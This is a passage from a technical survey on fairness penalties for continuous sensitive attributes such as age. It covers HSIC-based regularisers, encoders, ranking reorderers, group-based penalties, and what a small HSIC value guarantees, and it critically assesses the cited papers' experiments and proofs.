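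The choice of error measure may also have helped. Ridge regression minimises squared error and so estimates the mean, whereas support vector regression estimates something close to the median, which is better for absolute error. On the commuting data, only the support vector version clearly beat a baseline that predicts the mean for everyone. If a few very long commutes pull the mean above the median, a model could beat that baseline by predicting the median for everyone.

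A fairer comparison would use the HSIC penalty with support vector regression. This is possible because Li and colleagues' modified kernel is also a valid kernel and works with any kernel method.

Another test on the income data compared the kernel projection with a linear projection of the inputs, each followed by support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel. Beyond a certain point, running more iterations of the linear projection, up to 200, only increased the error. The kernel projection continued to improve fairness up to 140 iterations. Since ages in this survey are whole numbers, exact parity in expectation would need at most 95 conditions, but Störck and colleagues did not test that simpler constraint.

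On the crime data, they also protected the shares of Black and white residents together. Protecting only the share of Black residents already reduced the dependence on both, because the two shares are closely related. Protecting both gave slightly better trade-offs for the share of white residents.

Each iteration solves a system of n equations, so 85 iterations take roughly 85 times as long as one penalised ridge regression. The Nyström approximation, which estimates the inverse from a sample of the matrix's columns, gave similar results on the crime data with less computation. The method still has to store the full n × n matrix.

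### Finding the functions that reveal the attribute

Tan and colleagues instead look for a few directions, which are functions of the inputs, that together contain everything the inputs reveal about S. They then keep only functions uncorrelated with them. If m directions are enough, the constraint has m conditions regardless of the sample size. They point out that treating every direction as informative about S also meets their requirement, but leaves only the constant function 0. The method therefore needs a kernel for which a small m is enough.

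To find the functions, they sort people by S, cut the list into slices of about equal size, and look for functions whose averages differ most between slices relative to the variation within them. Ten slices of age give at most nine functions. Unlike Störck and colleagues' regression, this method detects an input equal to S², because that input's average differs between slices. The drawback is that slicing still groups the attribute, although only to choose the directions.

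They prove that the remaining functions have no covariance with S if the features follow a normal distribution or a similar symmetric one. Full independence requires the features and S to be jointly normal. They justify assuming normality by citing a theorem that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are nearly normal. But the theorem is about typical projections, and training selects an unusual one that predicts Y well.

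A user who wants less than full fairness sets a number ε between 0 and 1. This number is the cosine of the largest angle between the space of allowed models and the fair space, unless the most predictive space is already closer to the fair space. At ε = 1, every allowed function is fair, and at ε = 0 the model uses the most predictive space. At ε = 0.9, every allowed function of length 1 is within a distance of 0.44 of a fair one.

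Tan and colleagues tested a Gaussian process built on this space in three regression tasks, each with two protected attributes, including age in two tasks. It had lower errors at a given level of fairness than Komiyama and colleagues' 2018 method, the only baseline that could protect several attributes. However, they measured fairness by the ordinary correlation between the predictions and each attribute separately, which can miss nonlinear dependence and discrimination against combinations of attributes.

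*Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* changes the data instead of restricting the model. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2020) look for the features closest to the original kernel features such that every linear prediction from them is uncorrelated with S. In the population, the solution subtracts from each person's features the average at that person's value of S, then adds back the overall average. If everyone in a sample has a different value of S and the averages are not smoothed, everyone gets the same features, so the collapse occurs here too.

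### Closed-form encoders

Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, study encoders, functions that turn the inputs into a short list of numbers for later predictions. They measure the dependence between an encoder f and S by HSIC with a linear kernel on f and a Gaussian kernel on S, and use the same measure for Y. With a weight θ between 0 and 1, they maximise

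$$(1-\theta)\,\mathrm{Dep}(f,Y)-\theta\,\mathrm{Dep}(f,S),$$

and require the encoder's outputs to be nearly uncorrelated with one another and to have a fixed scale. The best encoder comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem,

$$\big[(1-\theta)\,\Sigma_{YX}^*\Sigma_{YX}-\theta\,\Sigma_{SX}^*\Sigma_{SX}\big]f=\tau\,(\Sigma_{XX}+\gamma I)f.$$

Here Σ_YX and Σ_SX are the cross-covariance operators from functions of X to functions of Y and S, the star marks the operator that maps the other way, and γ is a small stabilising constant. The eigenvalue τ is the value of the objective for that direction. For example, a direction that depends three times as strongly on Y as on S has a positive τ as long as θ is below 0.75. The encoder keeps the directions whose τ is not negative, which also determines how many numbers it outputs.

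As θ approaches 1, only directions with no measured dependence on S remain. This is the infinite-weight limit, and with n distinct attribute values, the only encoders left give everyone the same output. In one synthetic test with continuous attributes, the number of outputs fell from 15 to 1. This collapse was correct because every input depended on S. When Sadeghi and colleagues kept all 15 outputs at every weight, the encoder never became independent of S.

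The same test shows the weakness of methods that try to predict S itself. Some of the attributes were sines and the matching inputs were cosines of the same random number, so the inputs determined the size of those attributes but not their sign, and the average attribute was the same at every input value. Adversarial methods, which train a second model to predict S from the encoder's output and penalise its success, could not remove this dependence. Störck and colleagues' regression also misses it, but the Gaussian kernel on S detects it.

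Sadeghi and colleagues' main test with a real numeric attribute used US census survey data to predict employment status, with age as S. The Washington State sample has about 53,000 training records. The encoder uses 5,000 random Fourier features, which are cosine waves that approximate a Gaussian kernel. Ages are whole numbers, so the strict limit removes at most 95 directions. Sadeghi and colleagues report much better trade-offs than with adversarial methods or a neural network with a full HSIC penalty. Removing age from the inputs made their trade-off slightly worse, as in Pérez-Suay and colleagues' experiments.

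They attribute the neural network's weaker results to gradient descent, which may miss the best solution. But the two methods also use different encoders, so the test cannot isolate this cause. Because the kernel on f is linear, the measure responds only to averages unless the encoder's outputs and the functions of S are jointly normal. They defend the assumption of joint normality with the same theorem as Tan and colleagues.

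### Reordering a finished ranking

When a model's scores are only used to rank people, one can remove some of the dependence after training. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, compare every pair of people and count how often the person with the higher attribute value ranks higher and how often lower. They call the ranking fair when the two counts are equal, which means the Kendall correlation between position and attribute is zero.

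Swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses only that pair, so it changes the difference between the counts by exactly 2. The algorithm repeatedly swaps neighbours whose order adds to the imbalance until it reaches the required level. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this reverses as few pairs as possible. A weighted version always makes the swap with the smallest difference in scores. This version is not always optimal, but in all cases with up to nine people and evenly spaced scores, the total weight of its reversals was at most 1.46 times the minimum.

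For example, suppose the scores rank four people from oldest to youngest, so the older person is ahead in all six pairs. Three swaps can move the oldest person to the bottom. The older person is then ahead in three of the six pairs, which counts as perfectly fair. But the other three people are still in order of age, so position and age remain strongly related.

Ferrara and colleagues checked how much dependence remained at the fairest setting. They rescaled HSIC to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives values before and after reordering. Its last column gives the largest distance, in standard deviations, between the attribute's distributions in any two of the top, middle and bottom thirds of the ranking.

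| Data set and attribute | Spearman correlation | HSIC | Distance between thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, poverty rate | 0.62 → 0.19 | 0.300 → 0.143 | 1.26 → 0.40 |
| COMPAS, age | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.131 → 0.042 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| Law School, undergraduate grades | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.032 → 0.003 | 0.47 → 0.15 |
| German Credit, age | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.005 → 0.005 | 0.16 → 0.17 |

On the crime data, almost half of the HSIC remained. Ferrara and colleagues explain that their criterion measures only monotone dependence, in which positions tend to rise or fall steadily with the attribute. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Spearman correlation also measures monotone dependence and was still 0.19. It probably remained because Kendall correlation counts every pair equally, while Spearman correlation gives more weight to pairs far apart in the ranking. The least disruptive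 swaps involve people with similar scores, so the algorithm can balance the counts by reversing many close pairs and leaving most distant pairs in their original order.

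## Grouping the attribute compared with treating it as a number

The common alternative to these methods is to split a numeric attribute into groups, such as people under and over 40, and penalise differences between the groups' predictions. Group penalties are easy to compute and explain, and they are closely related to HSIC.

### HSIC with two groups

Suppose S is 1 for a share p of people and 0 for the remaining share q, and put a linear kernel on it. Write φ(Ŷ) for the features of a prediction, and μ₁ and μ₀ for their averages in the two groups. The covariance between the features and S is

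$$E[\varphi(\hat Y)S]-E[\varphi(\hat Y)]\,E[S]=p\mu_1-p(p\mu_1+q\mu_0)=pq(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

HSIC is the squared length of this vector. The squared length of μ₁ − μ₀ is the squared MMD between the two groups' prediction distributions, so

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=p^2q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

If the kernel on the predictions is also linear, the MMD is the gap between the two average predictions.

The factor p²q² is 0.0625 when the groups are equally large and 0.00226 when one group makes up 5% of people. HSIC therefore penalises the same gap about 28 times less in the second case.

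The effect on training is smaller, because the prediction error also gives little weight to a small group. Suppose a model can shift each group's predictions freely and minimises squared error. Reducing the gap from g₀ to g then adds at least pq(g₀ − g)² to the error. With the penalty ηp²q²g², the gap that minimises the sum of error and penalty is g₀/(1 + ηpq). At η = 16, this leaves 20% of the original gap when the groups are equal in size, but 57% when one group makes up 5% of the data.

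Small groups also weaken guarantees. The constant in *FairSplit*'s bound on the gap between groups can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share. In practice, the method still worked with small groups. On reoffending data divided into four groups by sex and age, the smallest containing 5% of people, it reduced the largest gap in predicted rates from 35 percentage points to 17.

### Reweighting and normalisation

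There are two simple corrections. One is to normalise the attribute's side of HSIC, as Li and colleagues do. For a yes/no attribute, this divides HSIC by pq, the variance of S, and leaves pq × MMD². The other is to weight people so that both groups count equally, which gives a constant multiple of MMD². The table shows how much of a gap in averages remains in the same model, with η set for each penalty so that 20% remains when the groups are equal in size.

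| Penalty on a gap g | η | Left with equal groups | Left with a 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, p²q²g² | 16 | 20% | 57% |
| Normalised, pqg² | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Reweighted, g² | 1 | 20% | 5% |

Normalisation makes the result independent of group size, because the penalty then weights the groups the same way the error does. Reweighting corrects small groups more strongly than large ones, which may be what a user wants, but it makes the penalty noisier. A batch of 256 people contains about 13 members of a 5% group, so the standard error of the gap is 0.28 standard deviations of the predictions, compared with 0.125 for equal groups.

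Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study two other penalties that do not depend on group shares. The first is the squared Wasserstein distance, the average squared change needed to turn one group's predictions into the other's. Under this penalty, a model that knows each person's group pairs people across groups and shrinks the difference within every pair by the factor pq/(pq + η), the same factor as in the last row of the table. The second is total variation, which counts the people whose predictions are not matched by an equal prediction in the other group. Under this penalty, the model gives a pair the same prediction if pq times their squared difference is below η, and otherwise leaves both predictions unchanged. With equal groups, incomes in thousands of euros and η = 25, only pairs less than 10,000 euros apart become equal.

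Both results assume two groups, which Generali Lince and colleagues call restrictive but common. In Communities and Crime, one of their data sets, the attribute is a percentage, so it has to be split into two groups first.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz regulariser

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposes another way to compare two groups. Let a and b be the average kernel similarity between predictions within each group, and c the average similarity across groups. Then

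$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=a+b-2c,\qquad D_{CS}=\ln a+\ln b-2\ln c.$$

If a and b are 0.8 and c is 0.6, the squared MMD is 0.40 and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 0.58. Unlike MMD, the divergence depends only on the angle between the groups' average features.

The paper argues that this makes the penalty less sensitive than HSIC to sampling noise in small groups. This is doubtful because the divergence gives both groups equal weight, so noise from a small group counts fully, whereas HSIC multiplies that noise by p²q² along with the signal. The paper also proves that, for two normal distributions, the divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distributions differ, and presents this as a tighter bound on unfairness. But a smaller penalty does not necessarily control unfairness any better, and a larger η cancels a difference in scale.

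The experiments use the same neural network to compare it with several penalties on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in predicted rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 | 12.4 |
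| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 3.8 | 6.8 |

Mutual information came closest to demographic parity, while the new penalty had the best accuracy and the smallest gap in true positive rates. Each row shows only one fairness weight per method, so the table does not show which penalty is most accurate at a given level of fairness. The attribute is also binary, so the comparison avoids the main difficulty of estimating dependence on a numeric attribute. The paper suggests extending the method to numeric attributes by comparing the joint distribution of Ŷ and S with the distribution under independence, but its experiments use only categorical attributes.

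Its tests of the kernel width raise further doubts. At a width of 10, the value reported for the main experiments, the gap in predicted rates was 20.3 points, more than without any penalty. At a width of 1, the gap was 3.4 points, but accuracy was only 24.8%. That is the share of people with high incomes, so the network was probably predicting a high income for almost everyone. The reported accuracy in a separate test with the same kernel and width is 84.7%.

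### What a split at the median misses

Group penalties require a numeric attribute to be divided into groups first. Suppose S is uniform between 0 and 1, the prediction is Ŷ = 2S mod 1, and S is split at its median. Ŷ rises from 0 to 1 within each half, so both groups have the same distribution of predictions. Every penalty on the difference between these distributions is therefore zero, even MMD with a Gaussian kernel, although S completely determines Ŷ. The correlation between S and Ŷ is 0.5, so even a simple correlation penalty on the undivided attribute would detect the dependence.

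Training with a median split can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the outcome is S itself, and the model can compute S from its inputs. The most accurate prediction with equal averages in both halves is S + 1/4 below the median and S − 1/4 above it, which is the same sawtooth at half the height. Someone just below the median gets a prediction of 0.75 and someone just above it gets 0.25, although they are almost the same age.

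The split also adds more error than necessary for the fairness it achieves. The sawtooth keeps a quarter of the variance of S, and its squared error is three quarters of that variance. With plenty of data, Li and colleagues' normalised penalty would flatten the slope evenly. Halving the slope would keep the same quarter of the variance, with a squared error of one quarter of the variance of S. At the same error as the split, the penalty would leave less than 2% of the variance.

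### What finer groups cost

Adding groups quickly reduces the problem when the pattern is a broad trend. With k equal groups, the sawtooth has k teeth and keeps 1/k² of the variance, or 4% for five groups and 1% for ten.

Narrower groups contain fewer people, so their averages are noisier. Suppose predictions for 1,000 people are independent of age and have standard deviation σ. With 10 groups of 100, a group's average prediction typically differs from the true average by about 0.08σ through chance alone. With 100 groups of 10, the typical difference is 0.25σ. A penalty on the differences between groups also penalizes this noise, which pulls all predictions together. With one person per group, the differences disappear only if everyone receives the same prediction, as in the previous section.

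Small groups also make fairness measured on the training data a poor predictor of fairness on new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between the two for the case of two groups, and the bound contains the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people, this term is about five times as large when one group has 50 members as when both have 500.

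Grouping also discards the order of the attribute's values. A penalty on group differences treats people in their twenties and thirties as no more alike than people in their twenties and eighties. A kernel on age uses 39-year-olds to help estimate the average prediction at 41, which is why it can work with exact ages. With several attributes, the number of groups also multiplies. Splitting each of the ten demographic attributes that Petrulionyte and colleagues protect into only two parts would create 1,024 groups for 1,994 communities.

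### General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization

*General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* (Oneto, Donini and Pontil, 2020) groups both the outcome Y and the sensitive attribute S, using K intervals for Y and Q intervals for S that the user chooses. People in the same interval are treated as indistinguishable, so the intervals should reflect differences that matter. For instance, Oneto and colleagues would not call a group of students mistreated because its average grade differs by less than 5% of the mark range.

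For each combination of an outcome interval k and an attribute group q, let P^{k,q} be the share of people whose prediction falls in the same interval as their true outcome. Unfairness is the average difference in these shares between attribute groups with the same outcome interval:

$$\frac{1}{KQ^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p,q=1}^{Q}\left|P^{k,p}-P^{k,q}\right|.$$

With a yes/no outcome and two groups, a value of zero is equivalent to equalised odds. With more outcome intervals, a value of zero is a weaker condition, because the measure ignores which intervals the wrong predictions fall in. Suppose 60% of the students with middling grades in each of two income groups get the right prediction. If all the wrong predictions are too low for poorer students and too high for richer ones, the measure is still zero.

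Such counts change in jumps, so they are hard to optimise. Oneto and colleagues replace them with the average error Ŷ − Y in each cell, which gives a convex problem. Their kernel version drops Y and compares average predictions. The two constraints agree only if the compared cells have the same average outcome, which is roughly true when the outcome intervals are narrow. With a single outcome interval, the first would require equal average errors and the kernel version would require parity in expectation. If the user allows no unfairness, the kernel version imposes K(Q − 1) linear conditions on the model.

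Their theorem applies when training uses a slightly looser limit than the unfairness ε the user wants. With high probability, the trained model is then almost as accurate as the best model that satisfies ε, and its true unfairness exceeds ε by at most an amount that shrinks as every cell gains people. For kernel methods and evenly filled cells, the average excess is proportional to √(KQ/n). Ten outcome intervals and five attribute groups make 50 cells, so the bound requires about 50 times as many people as it would without any division. The rate is 1/√n, as Oneto and colleagues describe it, only if the number of cells stays fixed as the sample grows. The guarantee covers only differences between the chosen groups, so it doesn't limit differences within a group.

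The method was tested on Communities and Crime and on the records of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, where the task was to predict first-semester grades. The table gives results for kernel models that do not use the attribute as an input and are trained with no unfairness allowed. Error is the mean absolute percentage error.

| Outcome intervals | Attribute groups | Crime: error | Crime: unfairness | Grades: error | Grades: unfairness |
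|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.14 | 13.7 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 14.1 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2 | 14.8 | 0.04 | 22.4 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.05 | 17.8 | 0.04 |

The sensitive attribute in the crime data is always the share of Black residents. In the grades data, it is sex in the first three rows and income in the last. With ten outcome intervals, the ordinary crime model had an error of 8.9 and an unfairness of 0.17, so the constraint barely reduced accuracy with two groups and reduced it somewhat more with five. For grades by income, the constraint reduced unfairness from 0.16 to 0.04 and raised the error from 15.9 to 17.8.

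Doubling the number of outcome intervals from 10 to 20 raised the error by about 60% on both data sets. Oneto and colleagues conclude that more intervals make the model fairer, but changing the number of intervals changes the fairness measure as well as the constraint. Fewer predictions land in the right interval when intervals are narrower, so the share that do falls for every group, and the differences between groups tend to shrink too. The crime results for five groups are also noisy, because each test used about 200 communities spread over 50 cells.

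The only baselines are models without a fairness constraint. Oneto and colleagues say that earlier methods for continuous attributes, including Fair Kernel Learning, do not extend naturally to categories. That claim is wrong for HSIC, which Pérez-Suay and colleagues had already applied to gender and race.

### Generalised demographic parity

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, introduced the measure that Störck and colleagues later used to compare methods. With m(s) for the average prediction at S = s, the formula is

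$$\Delta_{GDP}=E\,\big|m(S)-E[\hat Y]\big|.$$

For a yes/no attribute, the measure equals 2pq times the gap between the groups, where p and q are the groups' shares. A gap therefore counts about a fifth as much when one group's share is 5% as when it is 50%. As with the normalised penalty, this matches the weighting in the squared error, so in the earlier two-group model the penalty reduces the gap by η whatever the groups' shares, until the gap reaches zero. For the sawtooth Ŷ = 2S mod 1, the measure is 0.25, the same as for Ŷ = S.

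Jiang and colleagues give two ways to estimate m(s). The histogram method cuts S into equal bins and averages the predictions in each. (The main text prints these averages as sums, but the appendix has the right formula.) The kernel method takes a weighted average of the predictions at each value s on a grid, with less weight on people whose attributes are further from s. It then multiplies each absolute deviation from the overall average by the estimated density of S and adds up the results. With n people and M grid points, both methods take on the order of Mn operations.

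Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the best bin width or bandwidth, the mean squared error of the estimate falls at least as fast as n^(−2/3) for the histogram and n^(−4/5) for the kernel. At these rates, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as many people with bins and about 316 times as many with a kernel. Both rates are only upper bounds, so the histogram could converge faster than its bound, and the comparison doesn't prove that the kernel method is better, although Jiang and colleagues say it does. Their simulations are more convincing evidence. With 1,000 points from a range of normal distributions, the kernel estimate was always more accurate, and it depended less on the bandwidth than the histogram estimate did on the bin width.

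Another of their theorems, meant to connect the measure to adversarial training, states that the best adversary's score, 1 minus its average error in guessing S, is at least Δ_GDP. When S and the predictions lie between 0 and 1, this holds for every model, because an adversary that always guesses 0.5 scores at least 0.5 and Δ_GDP cannot exceed 0.5. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that reducing the adversary's score will reduce the measure.

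The grid becomes too large with several attributes. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculated that 18 grid values for each of ten attributes would require 3.6 trillion points, so they reduced the attributes to two combinations before using the method. Averaging over the people in the sample would avoid the need for a grid, but not the underlying difficulty that few people are close to one another in ten dimensions.

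### Direct tests

Few experiments compare the same penalty with and without grouping. In the FairCOCCO experiments, the rival that split attributes at the median also used a different penalty, so its weaker results do not isolate the effect of the split. The main direct tests are those of Jiang and colleagues, who ran three pairs of methods:

- Generalised demographic parity with the kernel estimate and with bins
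- Mary and colleagues' maximal-correlation penalty with the exact attribute and with a two-way split
- Adversarial training with the exact attribute and with a two-way split

Small neural networks were trained to predict income on the Adult data, with age as the attribute, and crime rates, with the share of Black residents as the attribute. For all three methods, grouping the attribute gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than treating it as a number. On the Adult data, the kernel version was more than one percentage point more accurate than the other methods when Δ_GDP was very low. The same pattern appeared in a social network, where the task was to predict users' field of work, with age as the attribute. In that network, the kernel penalty reduced Δ_GDP by at least 80% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

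The tests also covered pairs of attributes, such as age and years of education. Grouping again made the results worse.

These results favour the kernel method, though, because Jiang and colleagues measured fairness with the kernel estimate of Δ_GDP, which that method minimises. A two-way split is also the crudest grouping, and by the calculation above, ten groups should capture nearly all of a broad trend. The comparison between bins and kernels is fairer, but it uses the same measure. Testing a range of group numbers with an independent measure would show how much precision a user loses by grouping.

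### When groups are the better choice

Sometimes a law or policy already divides the attribute into groups. US federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination in employment, so an employer needs to know how a model treats people on either side of 40. A smooth penalty on age may leave a gap between these two groups. The University of Genoa sets tuition fees by five official income bands. Oneto and colleagues used these bands as their groups, which makes differences between the groups easy to connect to the fee policy.

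Grouping is also better for audits and for explaining results to people without statistical training. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 500 younger applicants and 50% of 500 older ones. The gap of 10 points, with a standard error of about 3, is easy to understand, whereas an HSIC of 0.0138 has no such plain meaning.

A developer can train with exact ages and report results by group. The penalty then applies across the whole age range, which avoids the sawtooth, and the audit remains readable. If neither the law nor the application supplies boundaries, the auditor can search for them. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* looks for the groups with the most revealing disparities, though Petrulionyte and colleagues note that its search works for one or two attributes but is hard to extend to more. Searching many possible boundaries will also turn up some large gaps by chance,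 so the auditor should measure the gap again on people whose data were not used in the search.

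## What a small penalty guarantees

A penalised model usually finishes training with a small but nonzero HSIC. With characteristic kernels, an HSIC of zero means that the predictions and the attribute are independent. A small positive value is harder to interpret, but it still limits how strongly the predictions can depend on the attribute. How useful that limit is depends on which functions it covers, the sample size, and whether anyone retrains the model later.

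### The covariance bound

The cross-covariance operator Σ satisfies ⟨g, Σh⟩ = Cov(g(Ŷ), h(S)) for every g in the prediction's function space and every h in the attribute's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most ‖g‖ ‖Σh‖. The Hilbert-Schmidt norm is at least as large as the largest factor by which Σ can stretch a function, so ‖Σh‖ is at most ‖h‖√HSIC. Together,

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(\hat Y),h(S)\big)\big|\;\le\;\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}.$$

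The square root of HSIC therefore limits the covariance of every pair of functions, and the limit is looser for functions with larger norms. In the three-point example with Gaussian kernels of width 1, HSIC is 0.0138 and its square root is 0.117. No two functions of norm 1 can have a covariance above 0.117, and in this example one pair reaches it.

Let g be a bell curve as wide as the kernel and centred at some prediction, and let h be the same kind of curve centred at some age. Both have norm 1. The function h acts as a soft age group, in which people close to that age count almost fully and people far from it hardly count. Dividing the covariance by the average of h gives the difference between the average of g in the soft group and its average in the whole population. If the average of h is 0.1, this difference is at most 10√HSIC. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 therefore requires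 an HSIC of at most 0.000025. An HSIC of 0.0138 gives a limit of 1.17, which guarantees nothing, because g lies between 0 and 1 and the difference can never exceed 1.

### Why thresholds escape the bound

The bound applies only to functions with a finite norm, and with a Gaussian kernel these are extremely smooth. Even a bell curve has an infinite norm if its width is less than about 0.71 times the kernel's. The function g(y) = y also has an infinite norm, so the bound does not directly cover the average prediction, although sums of bell curves can approximate g well over a limited range.

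Decisions are a more serious problem. A lender that approves every score above 0.5 applies a step function, which has no finite norm. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.499 and everyone in a second, equally large group scores 0.501. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the scores and a linear kernel on the group, HSIC is 0.00000025, yet the lender approves everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

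Replacing the decision D with a smooth function g that is close to it still gives a bound. If h lies between 0 and 1, the covariance between D and h(S) is at most ‖g‖ ‖h‖√HSIC plus the average difference between D and g. Making g steeper brings it closer to the decision but increases its norm. The bound is useful when few people score near the threshold, because a gentle g with a small norm is then accurate for almost everyone. In the example, however, everyone scores near the threshold. A developer who knows the threshold in advance should measure the gap in decisions directly.

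### Strong dependence with a tiny HSIC

The bound is also weaker for rapidly changing patterns, since these have large norms. Kalinke and Szabó (2024), in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels*, use a formula that shows why. HSIC adds up squared differences between characteristic functions, as distance covariance does, but with weights set by the kernel. If the kernel gives a frequency almost no weight, dependence at that frequency adds almost nothing to HSIC.

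An example on a circle shows how far this can go. Let S be the time of year when a person was born and Ŷ the time of day at which a scheduling system places their appointment, both written as angles. Suppose their joint density is

$$p(y,s)=\frac{1+\sin(\omega y)\,\sin(\omega s)}{4\pi^2},$$

where ω is a whole number. Each variable on its own is uniform, so under independence the density would be 1/(4π²) everywhere.

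The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here the distance from independence is 2/π², or about 0.20, for every ω. Given either a real pair or a birthday and an appointment from two different people, someone who knew the density could tell which it was 60% of the time. The correlation between sin(ωŶ) and sin(ωS) is 0.5 for every ω.

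Now use the kernel

$$m(a,b)=\sum_{j\ge 0} e^{-j^2/2}\cos\big(j(a-b)\big)$$

on both variables. Its weights fall with frequency in the same way as those of a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Only the term with j = ω responds to the dependence, which gives HSIC = exp(−ω²)/16.

| ω | Total variation from independence | Correlation of the sines | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.0011 |
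| 3 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

At ω = 5, distinguishing this HSIC from zero would take a sample of hundreds of billions of people. Someone who knew to check the two sines would detect their correlation with a few dozen. The covariance bound still holds, with equality for this pair of functions. Their covariance is 0.25 at every ω, but the product of their norms is about 268,000 at ω = 5.

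A narrower kernel only moves the problem to higher frequencies. The weights of any such kernel add up to a finite value, m(a, a), so they eventually fall towards zero, but how fast they fall matters a great deal. Between ω = 1 and ω = 5, HSIC shrinks by a factor of about 26 billion. With weights of 1/ω², as in distance covariance, it would shrink by a factor of 625. The normalised measure behind FairCOCCO, with its usual stabilising constant of 0.0001, would shrink by a factor of about 3,000.

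Patterns this rapid are probably rare in practice, since few models produce scores that rise and fall every couple of years of age. But if such a pattern improves accuracy, training may well keep it, because removing it would hardly lower the penalty.

With Gaussian kernels, a large HSIC does prove that the dependence is substantial, because √HSIC is at most √2 times the total variation distance from independence. HSIC is therefore better evidence that a model is unfair than that it is fair.

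### From the sample to the population

A developer can only estimate HSIC from data, and with n observations, the error in estimating its square root shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Kalinke and Szabó proved this limit by comparing two pairs of normal variables, one independent and the other with a correlation of 1/√n. Nobody can reliably tell from n observations which pair produced the data. But the square roots of their HSIC values differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so any estimator must be wrong by about that much for at least one of them.

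They also give the constant for Gaussian kernels. With one prediction, one attribute and kernels of width 1, every estimator of √HSIC has some distribution for which it errs by at least 0.096/√n with probability at least 10%. For 10,000 people, that error is about 0.001. The earlier guarantee for soft age groups needed a √HSIC of at most 0.005, so a sample of that size could in principle support it, but a few hundred people would be too few.

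The simple estimator is also biased upward, which adds to this error. An unbiased version removes the bias. For independent standard normal variables and kernels of width 1, the simple estimator averages 0.179 × (n − 1)/n² on samples of size n. This is 0.0027 in mini-batches of 64 and 0.0007 in batches of 256. By Kalinke and Szabó's exact formula for normal variables, correlations of about 0.27 and 0.14 would give the same population values. The bias depends on the batch size, so training on a million people in batches of 64 gives the same bias as a sample of 64.

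Selection is another reason for caution. Training picks the function with a low penalty on these particular people, so its penalty on new people will tend to be higher. With a linear kernel on the predictions, a short argument limits the difference. Let C be the cross-covariance operator between functions of the inputs and functions of the attribute, and let Ĉ be its estimate from the sample. The square root of the population HSIC is ‖Cf‖, the square root of the estimate is ‖Ĉf‖, and

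$$\lVert Cf\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\hat C f\rVert+\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert C-\hat C\rVert .$$

The distance between C and Ĉ shrinks at the rate 1/√n and does not depend on f. The inequality therefore holds for whichever function training selects, even though the selection used the same data. The ridge weight λ also protects fairness on new people, as well as accuracy, by keeping ‖f‖ small. However, the allowance is large. For a function of norm 5 trained on 10,000 people, it is about 0.05, ten times the 0.005 above. Measuring HSIC on people whose data was not used in training avoids this problem.

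Some methods also have a proof of consistency. Oneto and colleagues, for example, proved it for both accuracy and fairness with binned attributes. For a penalty with a fixed η, consistency would mean that as the sample grows, the model approaches the best trade-off in the population for that η, which is still somewhat unfair. In the earlier linear model, a feature whose covariance with S is 0.5 keeps half its ordinary weight at η = 4, however many people are in the sample.

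### Why equalised odds is harder to verify

An auditor can check a finished model for demographic parity with a permutation test. The auditor shuffles the attribute values among held-out people many times, recomputing HSIC each time, and checks whether the HSIC of the unshuffled data is unusually large by comparison. Shuffling makes the attribute independent of the predictions, so the test has the correct false alarm rate at any sample size.

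When the outcome Y is continuous, no test for equalised odds can both limit false alarms and reliably detect violations without further assumptions about the data. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that a test which keeps false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence will detect any given violation at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and flagging one model in 20 at random.

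*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* uses a digit far down in the conditioning variable to show why conditional independence is hard to test. Suppose the thirtieth decimal place of the outcome, which is the conditioning variable here, affects both the prediction and the attribute. The two are then strongly related among people whose outcomes look the same, but they are independent given the exact outcome, so the model satisfies equalised odds. For any unfair model and any given test, there is a fair model of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from the unfair one.

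Shah and Peters show that some violations have a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every fair distribution on the same bounded range, so not every violation is close to being fair. Testing is difficult because the fair distributions are too varied for any one test to allow for all of them.

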